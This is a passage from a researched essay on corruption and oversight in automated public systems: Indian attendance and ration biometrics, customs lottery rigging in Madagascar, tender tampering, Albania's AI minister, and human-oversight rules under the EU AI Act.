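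The officers entered these exemptions into the system, where state officials could easily see them, but the state lacked a practical way of punishing absence and was not very keen to find one. To deduct leave, officials had to send a notice, wait for a reply, and get approval from a director in another department before the accounts office could act. The sub-district officers never seriously tried to deduct it. State officials also worried that strict enforcement would drive doctors into private practice, where many could earn more. In three video conferences, the program's director criticized the officers for poor attendance in their areas, but attendance did not improve.

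This leniency may have been reasonable. If a village has only one doctor, his supervisor may prefer a doctor who works part of the week to no doctor at all. But the state could have openly required fewer days. It is easier for an outsider to check whether a doctor worked four required days a week than whether he had good reasons for missing two out of six.

The monitoring still did some good without enforcement. In areas with fingerprint readers, the share of babies born with low birth weight was 4.6 percentage points lower than the 17.7 percent elsewhere, perhaps because nurses spent more time on prenatal care. Mothers in these areas also paid more for their deliveries. Dhaliwal and Hanna suggest that some staff may have charged extra to make up for the burden of being monitored.

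Karnataka ended the program after the evaluation, according to J-PAL's *Limits of technological solutions to provider monitoring*. In February 2026, the state announced a new system that will tie the salaries of doctors in government hospitals to the days and hours of attendance that facial recognition confirms (Annapurna, 2026, *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance*). This links pay to attendance more directly than the earlier program did, but much of its effect will depend on who can excuse an absence.

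### Fingerprints and food

India distributes subsidized grain through ration shops run by local dealers. A dealer can record grain as going to a family that never came, then sell it on the open market. Grain that the government pays for but eligible families do not receive is called leakage. The government has tried to reduce leakage with Aadhaar, a national identity number linked to each person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. At the shop, a family member scans a fingerprint, and the system checks it against the national database.

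The check can also turn away people who are entitled to grain, because manual work and old age wear down fingerprints, connections fail, and clerks mistype numbers. Making the check stricter reduces how much grain dealers can claim for absent families, but it also wrongly excludes more people.

*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studied this trade-off in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India that introduced the fingerprint requirement in randomly selected areas first. Corruption fell during the reforms, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

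An earlier 2020 version of the research examined two stages of the reform separately. The fingerprint requirement did not reduce leakage by itself, and it cut the benefits of families without a registered Aadhaar number by 10 percent. Leakage fell substantially only when the state began using the shops' electronic records to decide how much grain to send them, and families received less at that stage too. The state did not randomize this second change, so its effects are less certain.

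Suppose a dealer's customers are entitled to 100 sacks a month, and the records show that he distributed 80. For the next month, the state now sends him only 80, because he should have 20 left. If he has already sold those 20 on the market, his customers may have to share what arrives. An honest dealer could also run short if he gave grain to people whose fingerprints failed without anyone entering it in the electronic record. He would then have a reason to turn such people away.

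*Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* (Singh and Chhatre, 2019) reports that 2.5 percent of the state's ration cards, or 94,030, failed the identity check in December 2017. Only 5,264 of them had also failed in November. A permanent list of exempt people would therefore have missed most of the December failures, so somebody has to be able to grant exemptions at the shop.

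### The dealer as overseer

After reports of deaths from hunger in 2017, the central government told states not to refuse grain to eligible families because of a failed fingerprint check. Dealers were to accept other proof of identity and record these cases separately for inspectors. Some states added other safeguards. In Andhra Pradesh, a village official could authorize the ration with his own fingerprint, which at least identified who had granted the exemption.

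These safeguards have often failed the people who needed them. According to the India Development Review, a 2020 survey found that more than 30 percent of people whose authentication failed at a ration shop did not get their rations. Technical alternatives, such as a one-time password sent to a family's phone, can also be less reliable than the original check. Singh and Chhatre (2018) reported in *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* that 18 percent of password checks in Delhi failed in March 2018, compared with 0.5 percent of fingerprint checks.

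A dealer is a poor choice of overseer because he can profit from wrongly granting an exemption and from wrongly refusing one. In Udaipur a false exemption saved a nurse from losing pay, but a dealer can grant one for a family that did not come and then sell the family's grain. He can also refuse a real exemption, tell the family that the machine has rejected them, and hope to keep their grain.

The best-documented fraud bypassed checks at the shop counter by altering the database. According to the Uttar Pradesh government's account in NDTV (2018), dealers and computer operators looked for families who had not collected their rations, replaced their Aadhaar numbers in the database, withdrew the grain with the substitute numbers, and then restored the originals. The government said that at least 950 shop owners in 43 districts were involved. The Free Press Journal reported that a later police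 investigation found single Aadhaar numbers linked to 90 to 100 fake beneficiaries, and that several supply inspectors came under legal scrutiny.

The fingerprint check worked as intended in these cases, matching a real finger to a number, but the number belonged to the wrong person. Somebody needs the power to change these numbers, because families lose their food when clerks make mistakes. The India Development Review describes a man whom a dealer turned away because his wife's name appeared twice on their card. A ban on corrections would have prevented the fraud in Uttar Pradesh, but it would also have left him without a remedy.

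There is much less direct evidence that dealers fake or sell exemptions at the counter. Scroll.in covered a public hearing in Jharkhand where villagers said that dealers were taking more than half of their grain and manipulating the online records. Such testimony is good evidence that the abuse happens, but not of how common it is. A matching fingerprint also proves only that someone came to the shop, not how much grain the dealer handed over.

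Even the total amount of leakage is disputed. Researchers often estimate it by comparing the grain that states collect from central depots with what families say they received. In an answer to the Parliament of India, the government called one such estimate fundamentally incorrect because it counted grain in transit and in reserve as missing. The objection to the size of the estimate is fair, but it doesn't show that all the missing grain reached families.

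### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The central government has since made identity checks stricter. A July 2025 order requires every eligible household to verify its members' identities electronically every five years, according to SCC Online's *Mandatory e-KYC for Ration cards every 5 Years* (2025). States must temporarily disable cards that nobody has used for six months, then carry out a field check within three months to decide whether the household is still eligible. The order allows a few exceptions for vulnerable groups, with documented justification.

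Unused cards are a sensible target because the fraud in Uttar Pradesh relied on families who did not collect their grain. But a family that the machine rejects for six months may look the same in the records as one that no longer needs food. The official who does the field check has to tell them apart, and he could charge either family for a favorable report.

Local authorities have been adding ways to pass the check. In June 2026, one district introduced iris scans at all 471 of its ration shops to help laborers and elderly people with worn fingerprints, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran. People who had had an artificial lens implanted since registering had to update their records first, which probably affected many of the same elderly people. In October, Kushinagar district in Uttar Pradesh began accepting one-time passwords when both fingerprint and iris checks failed, the Hindi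 newspaper Jagran reported.

Patrika, another Hindi newspaper, reported that the authority that runs Aadhaar also introduced face recognition for rations. Kashmir Life's *Face Authentication Not Mandatory for Ration Collection in Jammu Kashmir, Govt Clarifies* reported in November that the government of Jammu and Kashmir then had to reassure people that it was not compulsory there. Each extra method should reduce the number of people who need an exemption, but it will not help a family whose record is wrong.

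According to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026), an October 2026 notification from a different ministry lets people use other documents when biometric checks fail. It applies only to that ministry's own welfare schemes, which do not include rations. The notification leaves officials less to decide than a rule that asks for a "documented justification" without saying what counts as one.

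### What an outsider needs to verify

The record of an exemption should include enough detail for someone outside the office to check whether the reason was true. An entry of "survey work" in a nurse's register is too vague. If she had to name the village and a few of the households she visited, an inspector could go there and ask. The record should also name the official who approved the exemption, so that an inspector can see whether one supervisor excuses far more absences than others.

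Ration shops need a record of refusals as well as exemptions, because a family that leaves without food may appear in neither the distribution figures nor the exemption log. The device that checks identity can record failed checks automatically, and an inspector can compare them with the exemptions.

| Failed attempt on the reader | Exemption recorded | What an inspector should ask the family |
|---|---|---|
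| Yes | Yes | Did you receive the full ration? |
| Yes | No | Did the dealer turn you away? |
| No | Yes | Did you go to the shop at all? |
| No | No, and no ration collected | Did the dealer tell you that the machine was broken or the grain had run out? |

Inspectors need to question families as well as check the electronic records, because a dealer can create a failed attempt by pressing his own finger on the reader. Statistics may not expose him either. Suppose a shop serves 400 families and 2.5 percent of them have a genuine failure, so it should grant about ten exemptions a month. If the dealer adds five false ones, the total of 15 is still within normal variation. But if an inspector contacts three of those 15 families at random, the chance of reaching at least one that never received an exemption is 74 percent. If the inspector does the same the next month, the chance over the two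 months is 93 percent.

Having an inspector contact families to check exemptions works only if the families can answer safely and the dealer cannot choose whom the inspector contacts. This check puts the burden of proof on the official or dealer who grants the exemption. If the government instead required an elderly widow to collect certificates proving that her fingerprints had worn away, it might prevent some fraud, but she would need a favor from another official before she could get food.

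## Control of the software that replaced officials' choices

The ration dealers and computer operators accused of fraud in Uttar Pradesh could change the number that a fingerprint had to match, so they did not need an exemption from the fingerprint check. Every automated system has somebody with this kind of access. Even if a government abolishes interviews, appeals and exemptions, administrators still have to create accounts, correct records, install updates and restart the system when it fails. Some of the choices they make in doing this can decide who gets a job or a contract.

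If an administrator changes the software or its data before it produces a result, everyone attributes that result to the computer. There is no second result to compare it with, as there usually is when an official overrides the computer's result with his own.

An administrator can also sell many decisions while risking only one job. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of detection was enough to stop an engineer with 60,000 to lose from selling a disqualification worth 10,000. Suppose an administrator with the same 60,000 to lose can alter ten tenders, each worth 10,000 to somebody, and each alteration has a separate 20 percent chance of exposing him. The chance that at least one exposes him is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. His expected loss is about 54,000, but the ten buyers would together pay up to 100,000, so the detection rate that stopped the engineer would not stop him.

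On the other hand, a few administrators are easier to watch than hundreds of clerks. If the government watches them closely and cancels every altered award it finds, the buyers get nothing for their money and the deals collapse. This works only if someone outside the computer department knows what to look for. A study of customs inspections in Madagascar shows how an outsider can find this kind of manipulation and how the people responsible may respond.

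### The inspection lottery at Toamasina

Customs collected 48 percent of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019, most of it at the port of Toamasina. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) analyzes the port's import records from 2015 to 2018. Importers usually work through a broker, who registers an electronic declaration of the goods' type, weight and value. An inspector then checks the declaration and can raise the declared value or report fraud. The most common fraud is undervaluing the goods, which reduces the tax.

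A broker who knows which inspector will check a declaration can agree on a bribe in advance. The rules therefore required the software to assign each new declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest waiting. Fast inspectors would get more declarations, but they would get more from every broker, so no broker should have ended up with one inspector unusually often. The port manager could override the software and reassign a declaration, for example if an inspector was ill.

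High pay does little to deter bribery when hardly anyone loses it for misconduct. The inspectors earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's GDP per person, and received between 5 and 20 percent of the fines they issued. By Becker and Stigler's reasoning, this should have made them expensive to bribe, but in a survey of inspectors across the country, only 6 percent said that unethical behavior was punished. Close to a third said that businesses regularly threatened them.

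The port was small enough for people to know each other well. In a typical half-year, 16 inspectors dealt with 46 brokers, many of whom had worked in customs or hired people who had. Tirole thought long relationships like these would make corrupt bargains easier to keep.

### How to tell whether a lottery is rigged

Suppose a port has ten equally fast inspectors and a broker registers 100 declarations in half a year. Each inspector should receive about ten of them. The number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

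√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3,

so 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. If one inspector handled 25, that would be five standard deviations above the expected number. In a fair lottery, the chance that a given inspector would get 25 or more is about 1 in 77,000.

But some inspectors work faster than others. If this one handles 15 percent of all declarations at the port, she should get about 15 of the broker's 100. The standard deviation is then 3.6, and 25 is only 2.8 standard deviations above the expected number. An investigator therefore has to compare each inspector's share of one broker's declarations with her share of all declarations at the port.

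One unusual pair is weak evidence because there are so many pairs to compare. With 16 inspectors and 46 brokers, there are 736 possible pairs. An investigator who flags every pair that would occur less than 1 percent of the time by chance will flag about seven innocent pairs each half-year.

Chalendard and colleagues dealt with both problems by simulating the lottery thousands of times. They flagged a pair only if it occurred more often than in 99 percent of the simulated lotteries and this held across nearly all plausible estimates of how fast each inspector worked. About 10 percent of declarations belonged to such pairs. A second method, which allowed for inspectors working on different days of the week, gave almost the same figure.

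They also ran the test on two groups of imports where nobody had much reason to cheat. The first group owed no tax. The second belonged to trusted companies whose goods skipped inspection, although the software still assigned an inspector. The share of declarations in suspicious pairs was zero for the first group and 1 percent for the second. If an innocent quirk in the software had caused the suspicious pairs, it should have affected these imports too.

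The port manager reassigned 6 percent of declarations, and his changes made the pairings more lopsided. But the software's original assignments were already almost as lopsided as the final ones, so removing his power to override them would have left most of the manipulation in place.

His overrides were also easier to study because the customs data recorded each one. The software kept no log of which inspectors were connected when it assigned a declaration, so the researchers could not check individual assignments against the rule and had to rely on the overall pattern. Other signs pointed to the computer department. An outside auditor noticed that somebody was using the main administrator account several times a day, when a few times a year would be normal. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the department's head, who would not normally have dealt with clients.

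### What the favored pairings cost

A suspicious pairing could arise innocently if a broker works well with one inspector, so the researchers checked whether the declarations in these pairs were worth cheating on. Half of them had a potential tax bill above $20,000, compared with a quarter of other declarations. The more lopsided a pairing was, the lower the prices the broker tended to declare, relative to other importers' prices for similar goods.

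Inspectors checked such declarations less carefully, when they should have checked them more carefully. When an inspector's share of a broker's declarations was 10 percentage points higher than it should have been, she cleared them about 20 percent faster. She was also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, a large difference given that inspectors recorded it in only 8 percent of all cases. The pattern persisted after the researchers accounted for how busy the inspector was and how often she had dealt with the broker before.

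The average declaration in a suspicious pair brought in $11,423 in tax, and would have brought in an estimated $2,962 (26 percent) more without the excess pairing. Such declarations made up only about a tenth of the port's total, so the loss averaged over all declarations was roughly $300, or 3 percent of the average tax bill of $10,446.

In a typical half-year, two inspectors were responsible for 55 percent of the loss and five brokers for more than 70 percent. Yet the inspectors with the most suspicious pairings collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues, because they received more of the valuable declarations. For example, an inspector who collected 15,000 of the 20,000 due on each shipment would bring in more per declaration than one who collected the full 10,000 due on each, and a manager who looked only at revenue would prefer the first. Customs paid bonuses partly for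 revenue and fast clearance, so it may have been rewarding some of the people responsible for the largest losses.

### Moving the lottery outside customs

After the researchers showed their early results to the head of customs, he punished some inspectors, pressed others to retire and suspended the head of the computer department. On November 18, 2017, he also handed the lottery to GasyNet, an outside company that already assessed the risk of shipments. GasyNet used its own software to assign inspectors, and the suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

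The overly frequent pairings of brokers with particular inspectors came back about four months later. Staff in the computer department had apparently found a way to keep some declarations from reaching GasyNet. Of the 17,736 declarations registered in the year after the reform, 1,275, or 7.2 percent, never entered the lottery. These went disproportionately to inspectors who had been paired too often with the same broker before the reform. Not all of the 1,275 were corrupt, since the method held back everything that arrived in a given period, including declarations from brokers who probably knew nothing about it.

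The bypass provided a good test of the researchers' method. Even when inspectors are assigned at random, some brokers will get the same one unusually often. Among the declarations that GasyNet assigned, these chance pairings did not lead to faster clearance or fewer reports of fraud. The favorable treatment appeared only when somebody had withheld the declaration and it went to an inspector who handled that broker's declarations unusually often. If familiarity explained the earlier results, chance pairings should have had a similar effect.

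The bypass also undid much of the reform. The researchers estimate that the port's revenue in this period would have been 2.6 percent higher without it, only slightly less than the 3 percent loss before the reform. The scheme involved fewer declarations than before, but the port lost more revenue on each one. Without the manipulation, the tax on withheld declarations that went to a favored inspector would have more than doubled. These figures are rough, and because the reform was not a controlled experiment, other changes at the port could have affected revenue.

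An outside lottery protects only the cases that reach it, so someone has to check for cases that are withheld. GasyNet could identify the withheld declarations by comparing a list of all the declarations it had assigned to inspectors with a list of all those that had cleared customs. Any that appeared only on the second list had bypassed the lottery. Although the comparison is simple, the scheme did not come to light until about November 2018, some eight months after the suspicious pairings returned.

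Even for this one port, the study's evidence is limited. The researchers never saw a bribe, and their method misses brokers who wait to learn which inspector they have drawn before offering one. If every inspector took bribes on the same terms, brokers would have no reason to rig the lottery, and the pairings would look random. Random pairings therefore show that the lottery works, but they do not show that the inspectors are honest.

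### Tampering with exams, bids and court lotteries

Other cases of software tampering are less well measured, and most are known through police investigations. In one case, BKN disqualified 359 candidates from Indonesia's 2021 civil service round. In April 2022, Indonesian police announced that they had arrested 30 people, nine of them civil servants, over cheating in that round. Police accused the group of giving candidates outside help through the test computers, which the public scoreboard would not have revealed.

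An older and much larger scandal took place in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, where the state's exam board, known as Vyapam, ran entrance exams for medical colleges and recruitment tests for government jobs. After the case broke in 2013, police arrested the official in charge of exams and the board's senior computer specialist. Investigators accused them of helping to rig results for candidates who had paid. In 2017 India's Supreme Court cancelled the admissions of more than 600 medical students. The exam they had taken was centralized, so few local officials could influence it, but a handful of people at the board could influence all of it.

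In 2018 a losing bidder complained about water supply contracts in the same state, and the agency that ran the online tender portal found signs that somebody had changed bids after firms submitted them. In 2019 the police unit for economic crimes opened a case over nine tenders. An honest evaluation committee could not have prevented this kind of fraud, because it would have correctly ranked the bids using the altered prices. Police in Nepal have also investigated suspected tampering with bids on the national procurement portal.

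To expose changes made to bids after the deadline, the portal could calculate a short code from each sealed bid and publish all the codes at the deadline. The codes would not reveal the prices, but anyone could later check whether the opened bids still matched them. Giving each bidder a private receipt for its sealed price would not be enough. If an administrator lowered the favored firm's bid to just below Anton's, only the favored firm would have a receipt that no longer matched, and it would benefit from the change. Publishing the codes would not expose an administrator who reads the bids early and tells a friend.

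Assigning court cases to judges raises a similar issue. According to a World Bank survey that Chalendard and colleagues cite, 162 countries assign cases at random to deter corruption. In Poland, software run by the justice ministry has done this since 2018. The justice minister was also the chief public prosecutor at the time, so the same person headed both the ministry that ran the software and the prosecution in criminal trials. A civic group, the ePaństwo Foundation, asked to see the algorithm, and the ministry refused. In 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information.

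The Polish dispute was about secrecy, and the ruling did not establish that anyone had rigged an assignment. Publishing the algorithm was a reasonable demand, but it would not have settled whether assignments were rigged. Customs in Madagascar, for example, had a good rule for assigning inspectors, but the software often did not follow it. Tallying which judges received which cases would be a better test and would not require access to the code.

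### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government made a much bolder promise about software. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, an AI assistant with a human face and voice, as minister for public procurement. He said this would help make Albania a country where public tenders are "100% free of corruption". *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), the law firm Akin Gump's summary of the announcement, describes Diella's main task as assessing every bid independently and objectively. Diella had begun in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use government services.

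The promise addressed a real problem. Tirana Times describes public procurement as one of Albania's most scandal-prone sectors, and the European Commission has repeatedly called corruption in it a major obstacle to EU membership. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) runs the new minister, a chatbot it developed with Microsoft. Anliker, writing in the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung, notes that the agency reports directly to Rama. It also operates most of the government's other online systems.

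In December 2025, three months after the appointment, prosecutors announced that AKSHI's director and deputy director were under house arrest. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that eight people are accused of manipulating the agency's tenders. Prosecutors allege that two businessmen created a criminal group that used violence and hostage-taking to control who won the tenders.

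IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for the group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

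Prosecutors suspect this, but none of it has yet been proved in court. The tenders in question did not include Diella's development, so the case is evidence about the institution that controls the system rather than the system itself.

Reports disagree about how far the case has advanced, partly because they use legal terms differently. Koha, which carried a New York Times report from January 2026, said that the two officials had not been formally charged, while Anliker referred to an indictment. By August, according to IntelliNews, both officials faced charges of violating procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization. It also reported that two owners of technology companies faced charges, but that nobody had been indicted. At the end of that month, police arrested one of the two businessmen accused of creating the group.

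The most recent account, Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (November 3, 2026), describes the agency's former director as still under investigation. The High Court had lifted her house arrest, but she had to report to the police twice a month and could not leave the country.

### What Diella decides

Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders by early December 2026. In August, IntelliNews reported that Rama expected Diella to help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders "eventually", and that the government had not fully explained how. In November, 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* covered a video message in which the avatar presented a new system of centralized purchasing, much as a spokesperson would.

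The government has given conflicting dates for using AI in tenders. In September 2026, the economy minister said the aim was to introduce it by autumn 2027, according to *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a government news page from the Media and Information Agency. In October, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* quoted the same minister as saying its use would begin "within the autumn", which would normally mean autumn 2026.

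The headline may have shortened the September target, or the government may have brought the date forward. The September page is more explicit, and 2027 also fits better with later events. When Rama presented the new purchasing system in mid-November, he still described technology's role in the future tense. A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, was due to join Diella "soon", according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

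The planned role has also shrunk. At the November presentation, Rama said that technology would support every step of the process but people would still make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. In the typology that Putri and Syahrina use, this is one of the two lowest degrees of automation, whereas the original announcement sounded more like one of the highest.

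This may be a sensible retreat. The charges against AKSHI's leaders led some people to ask whether the agency could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption, according to a *New York Times* report reposted by Alfapress. An expert quoted in the report answered that the government had not interfered with the investigation and that only time would tell. If the people who run the software might be corrupt, it is safer to have a named official sign each award. But that official can also be bribed or threatened, and the original promise was meant to remove officials from the decision for that reason.

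The alleged scheme could have worked without anyone tampering with Diella. According to another Gazeta Shqip article, from October, investigators suspect that the criteria in several high-value tenders favored particular companies. An AI system that scored every bid without error would still apply those criteria, and its reputation for being incorruptible might make the result harder to challenge. The system also would not help a losing bidder who was kidnapped to make him drop his appeal.

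The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but not who would audit them. An outside auditor would need the bids, the administrators' instructions to the system and the exact version of the software to rerun a tender and compare the results. The auditor would also need a complete list of the contracts that ministries signed, preferably from the treasury that pays for them, to find any that never went through the system.

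## Human review of AI decisions: legal duties and observed behaviour

Albania's plan to have AI support every step of a tender while people make the decisions resembles what European Union law will soon require for many AI systems. The EU's AI Act, which Albania would have to adopt if it joined, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. These include software that screens job applicants, so a ministry in an EU country that used AI to rank Sari would need someone to oversee the system. The Act's original list of high-risk uses did not include evaluating bids for public contracts, so a system that ranked Anton's bid might not need an overseer.

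### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the amendments of July 2026, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

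- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 therefore guarantees an overseer the same powers to grant exemptions and override decisions that officials elsewhere have abused. For remote biometric identification systems, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

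The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must tell people if the system helps make decisions about them.

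Authority probably matters most for capture. If Sari's overseer has taken a course in statistics but needs her director's permission to depart from the ranking, the director controls the override. Article 26 does not define authority, and it lets the deployer organize its own resources for oversight, so the overseer can be a junior employee of the office whose decisions she is checking.

Neither article mentions bribery, conflicts of interest or pressure. A ministry could appoint a competent, well-trained overseer whose brother is one of the applicants, and neither article would require it to check for such ties. Bribery is still a crime, and Article 26 leaves the deployer's other legal obligations in place. One could argue that an overseer whose boss punishes her for overrides lacks the "authority" and "support" that the Act requires, but a court or regulator would have to adopt that interpretation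 before it protected anyone.

The record-keeping duty is modest too. Deployers must keep system-generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. At Toamasina, the scheme to withhold declarations from the inspection lottery ran for about eight months before it was discovered, so a deployer that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the earliest evidence. Article 26 also does not require overseers to record why they override the system.

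None of these duties applies yet. The law that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Even then it may be hard to tell who is complying. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective", or for when an overseer understands a system's limits well enough.

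### Green's case against relying on overseers

A deeper objection is that people may be unable to do what such laws require. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

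Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the machine produces. When officials use their discretion, they tend to override the machine in the wrong cases. None of the policies that require meaningful involvement defines it, and the usual ways of achieving it do not work well. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's recommendation made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

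Governments often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green points out that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. London police who reviewed live facial recognition matches, for example, judged them correct three times as often as they were. The problem is likely to get worse as AI systems improve, because the remaining mistakes will be harder for a person to see.

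Green also objects that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case before it partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. The court's reasoning gives little reassurance about cases where the score does change the sentence, and there is no reason to use the score if it never does.

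Oversight can also protect the people who decided to use a system, by shifting blame to the person overseeing it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective was careless, but the chief and the companies that sold the system had decided that officers should use it.

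Green proposes "institutional oversight", in which an agency must show, before using an algorithm, that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm is reliable, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgment. He argues that people should have only a small role when a decision needs little judgment and the algorithm is trustworthy, and should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable. In mixed cases they should also decide alone, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

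If the agency still wants an overseer, it would have to test whether people can do the job, first in laboratory experiments with members of the public and then with practitioners. It would also have to plan how to monitor overrides after launch. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the whole proposal. Green models this approval step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

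Green is mainly concerned with honest people who make mistakes, so his proposal fits corruption less well. Nobody offers an overseer bribes in a laboratory, so she could pass every test and start selling overrides a month later. The company selling the algorithm would also have a lot to gain from the approval. However, the proposal takes the decision about who may override away from the office that would profit from overrides. Green suggests monitoring overrides to find racial disparities, and the same records could show whether one contractor keeps benefiting from them.

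### Experiments with people in the overseer's role

Green's survey of the evidence is fairly pessimistic, but some experiments have more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on a school board. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance.

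The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the evaluation. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that consultants had. They told everyone that the score was 95 percent accurate.

Among 605 participants, 11.5 percent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm, compared with 11.9 percent when it came from consultants. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation instead. This suggests that people will overrule an algorithm, rather than defer to it blindly, when other information contradicts it.

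In a second experiment, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or a common Moroccan one, El Amrani. Among 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed her when her name was Moroccan and 8.6 percent when it was Dutch. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

The evidence for this is weak. The gap is about 14 people and is statistically significant only in a test that looks for a difference in the predicted direction. It was also much smaller among participants who thought an algorithm had produced the score (11.6 against 10.6 percent) than among those who thought consultants had (12.9 against 6.2 percent). That contrast could be due to chance, but the experiment is still weak evidence about how people treat algorithms in particular.

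When the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021, the pattern reversed. The civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name, and less likely to follow the score if it came from an algorithm. The Dutch government had resigned a few weeks earlier over a scandal in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The authorities' algorithm had used nationality to select claims for checking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination, which is plausible because about a third of the participants mentioned the scandal. But the pattern could also have reversed because these participants were civil servants rather than ordinary citizens, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

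The scandal is perhaps better evidence than the experiment. Tax officials checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask families for more information. The Dutch data protection authority found that the officials' own investigations were discriminatory too.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested professionals on a task closer to their work. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would make a good employee or borrower.

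They then recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals, who each chose between 12 pairs of these people as if they were hiring or lending. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done. Some decided alone, while others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which one they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

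The warning made little difference, and the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Without AI, they had somewhat favored women. The fair AI removed this preference but did not reduce bias by nationality. The generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

Yet the professionals often went against the AI's advice. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. They therefore probably weakened the generic AI's discrimination compared with letting it decide alone, but they weakened the influence of the fair AI's advice just as much. The European Commission (2025) concluded in a summary of the study that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

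The design made the overseers' task unusually hard because they saw only the information the AI used, plus gender and nationality when they oversaw the fair AI. They had nothing like the personnel officer's evaluation in the Dutch experiment, so they had few good reasons to disagree with the AI.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer, and when the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. The group is small, but its answers are relevant to Article 26, which lets the deployer choose its own overseer. If the deployer benefits from a discriminatory system, an overseer who thinks like these professionals could leave it in place without being bribed.

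### Bail judges in Kentucky

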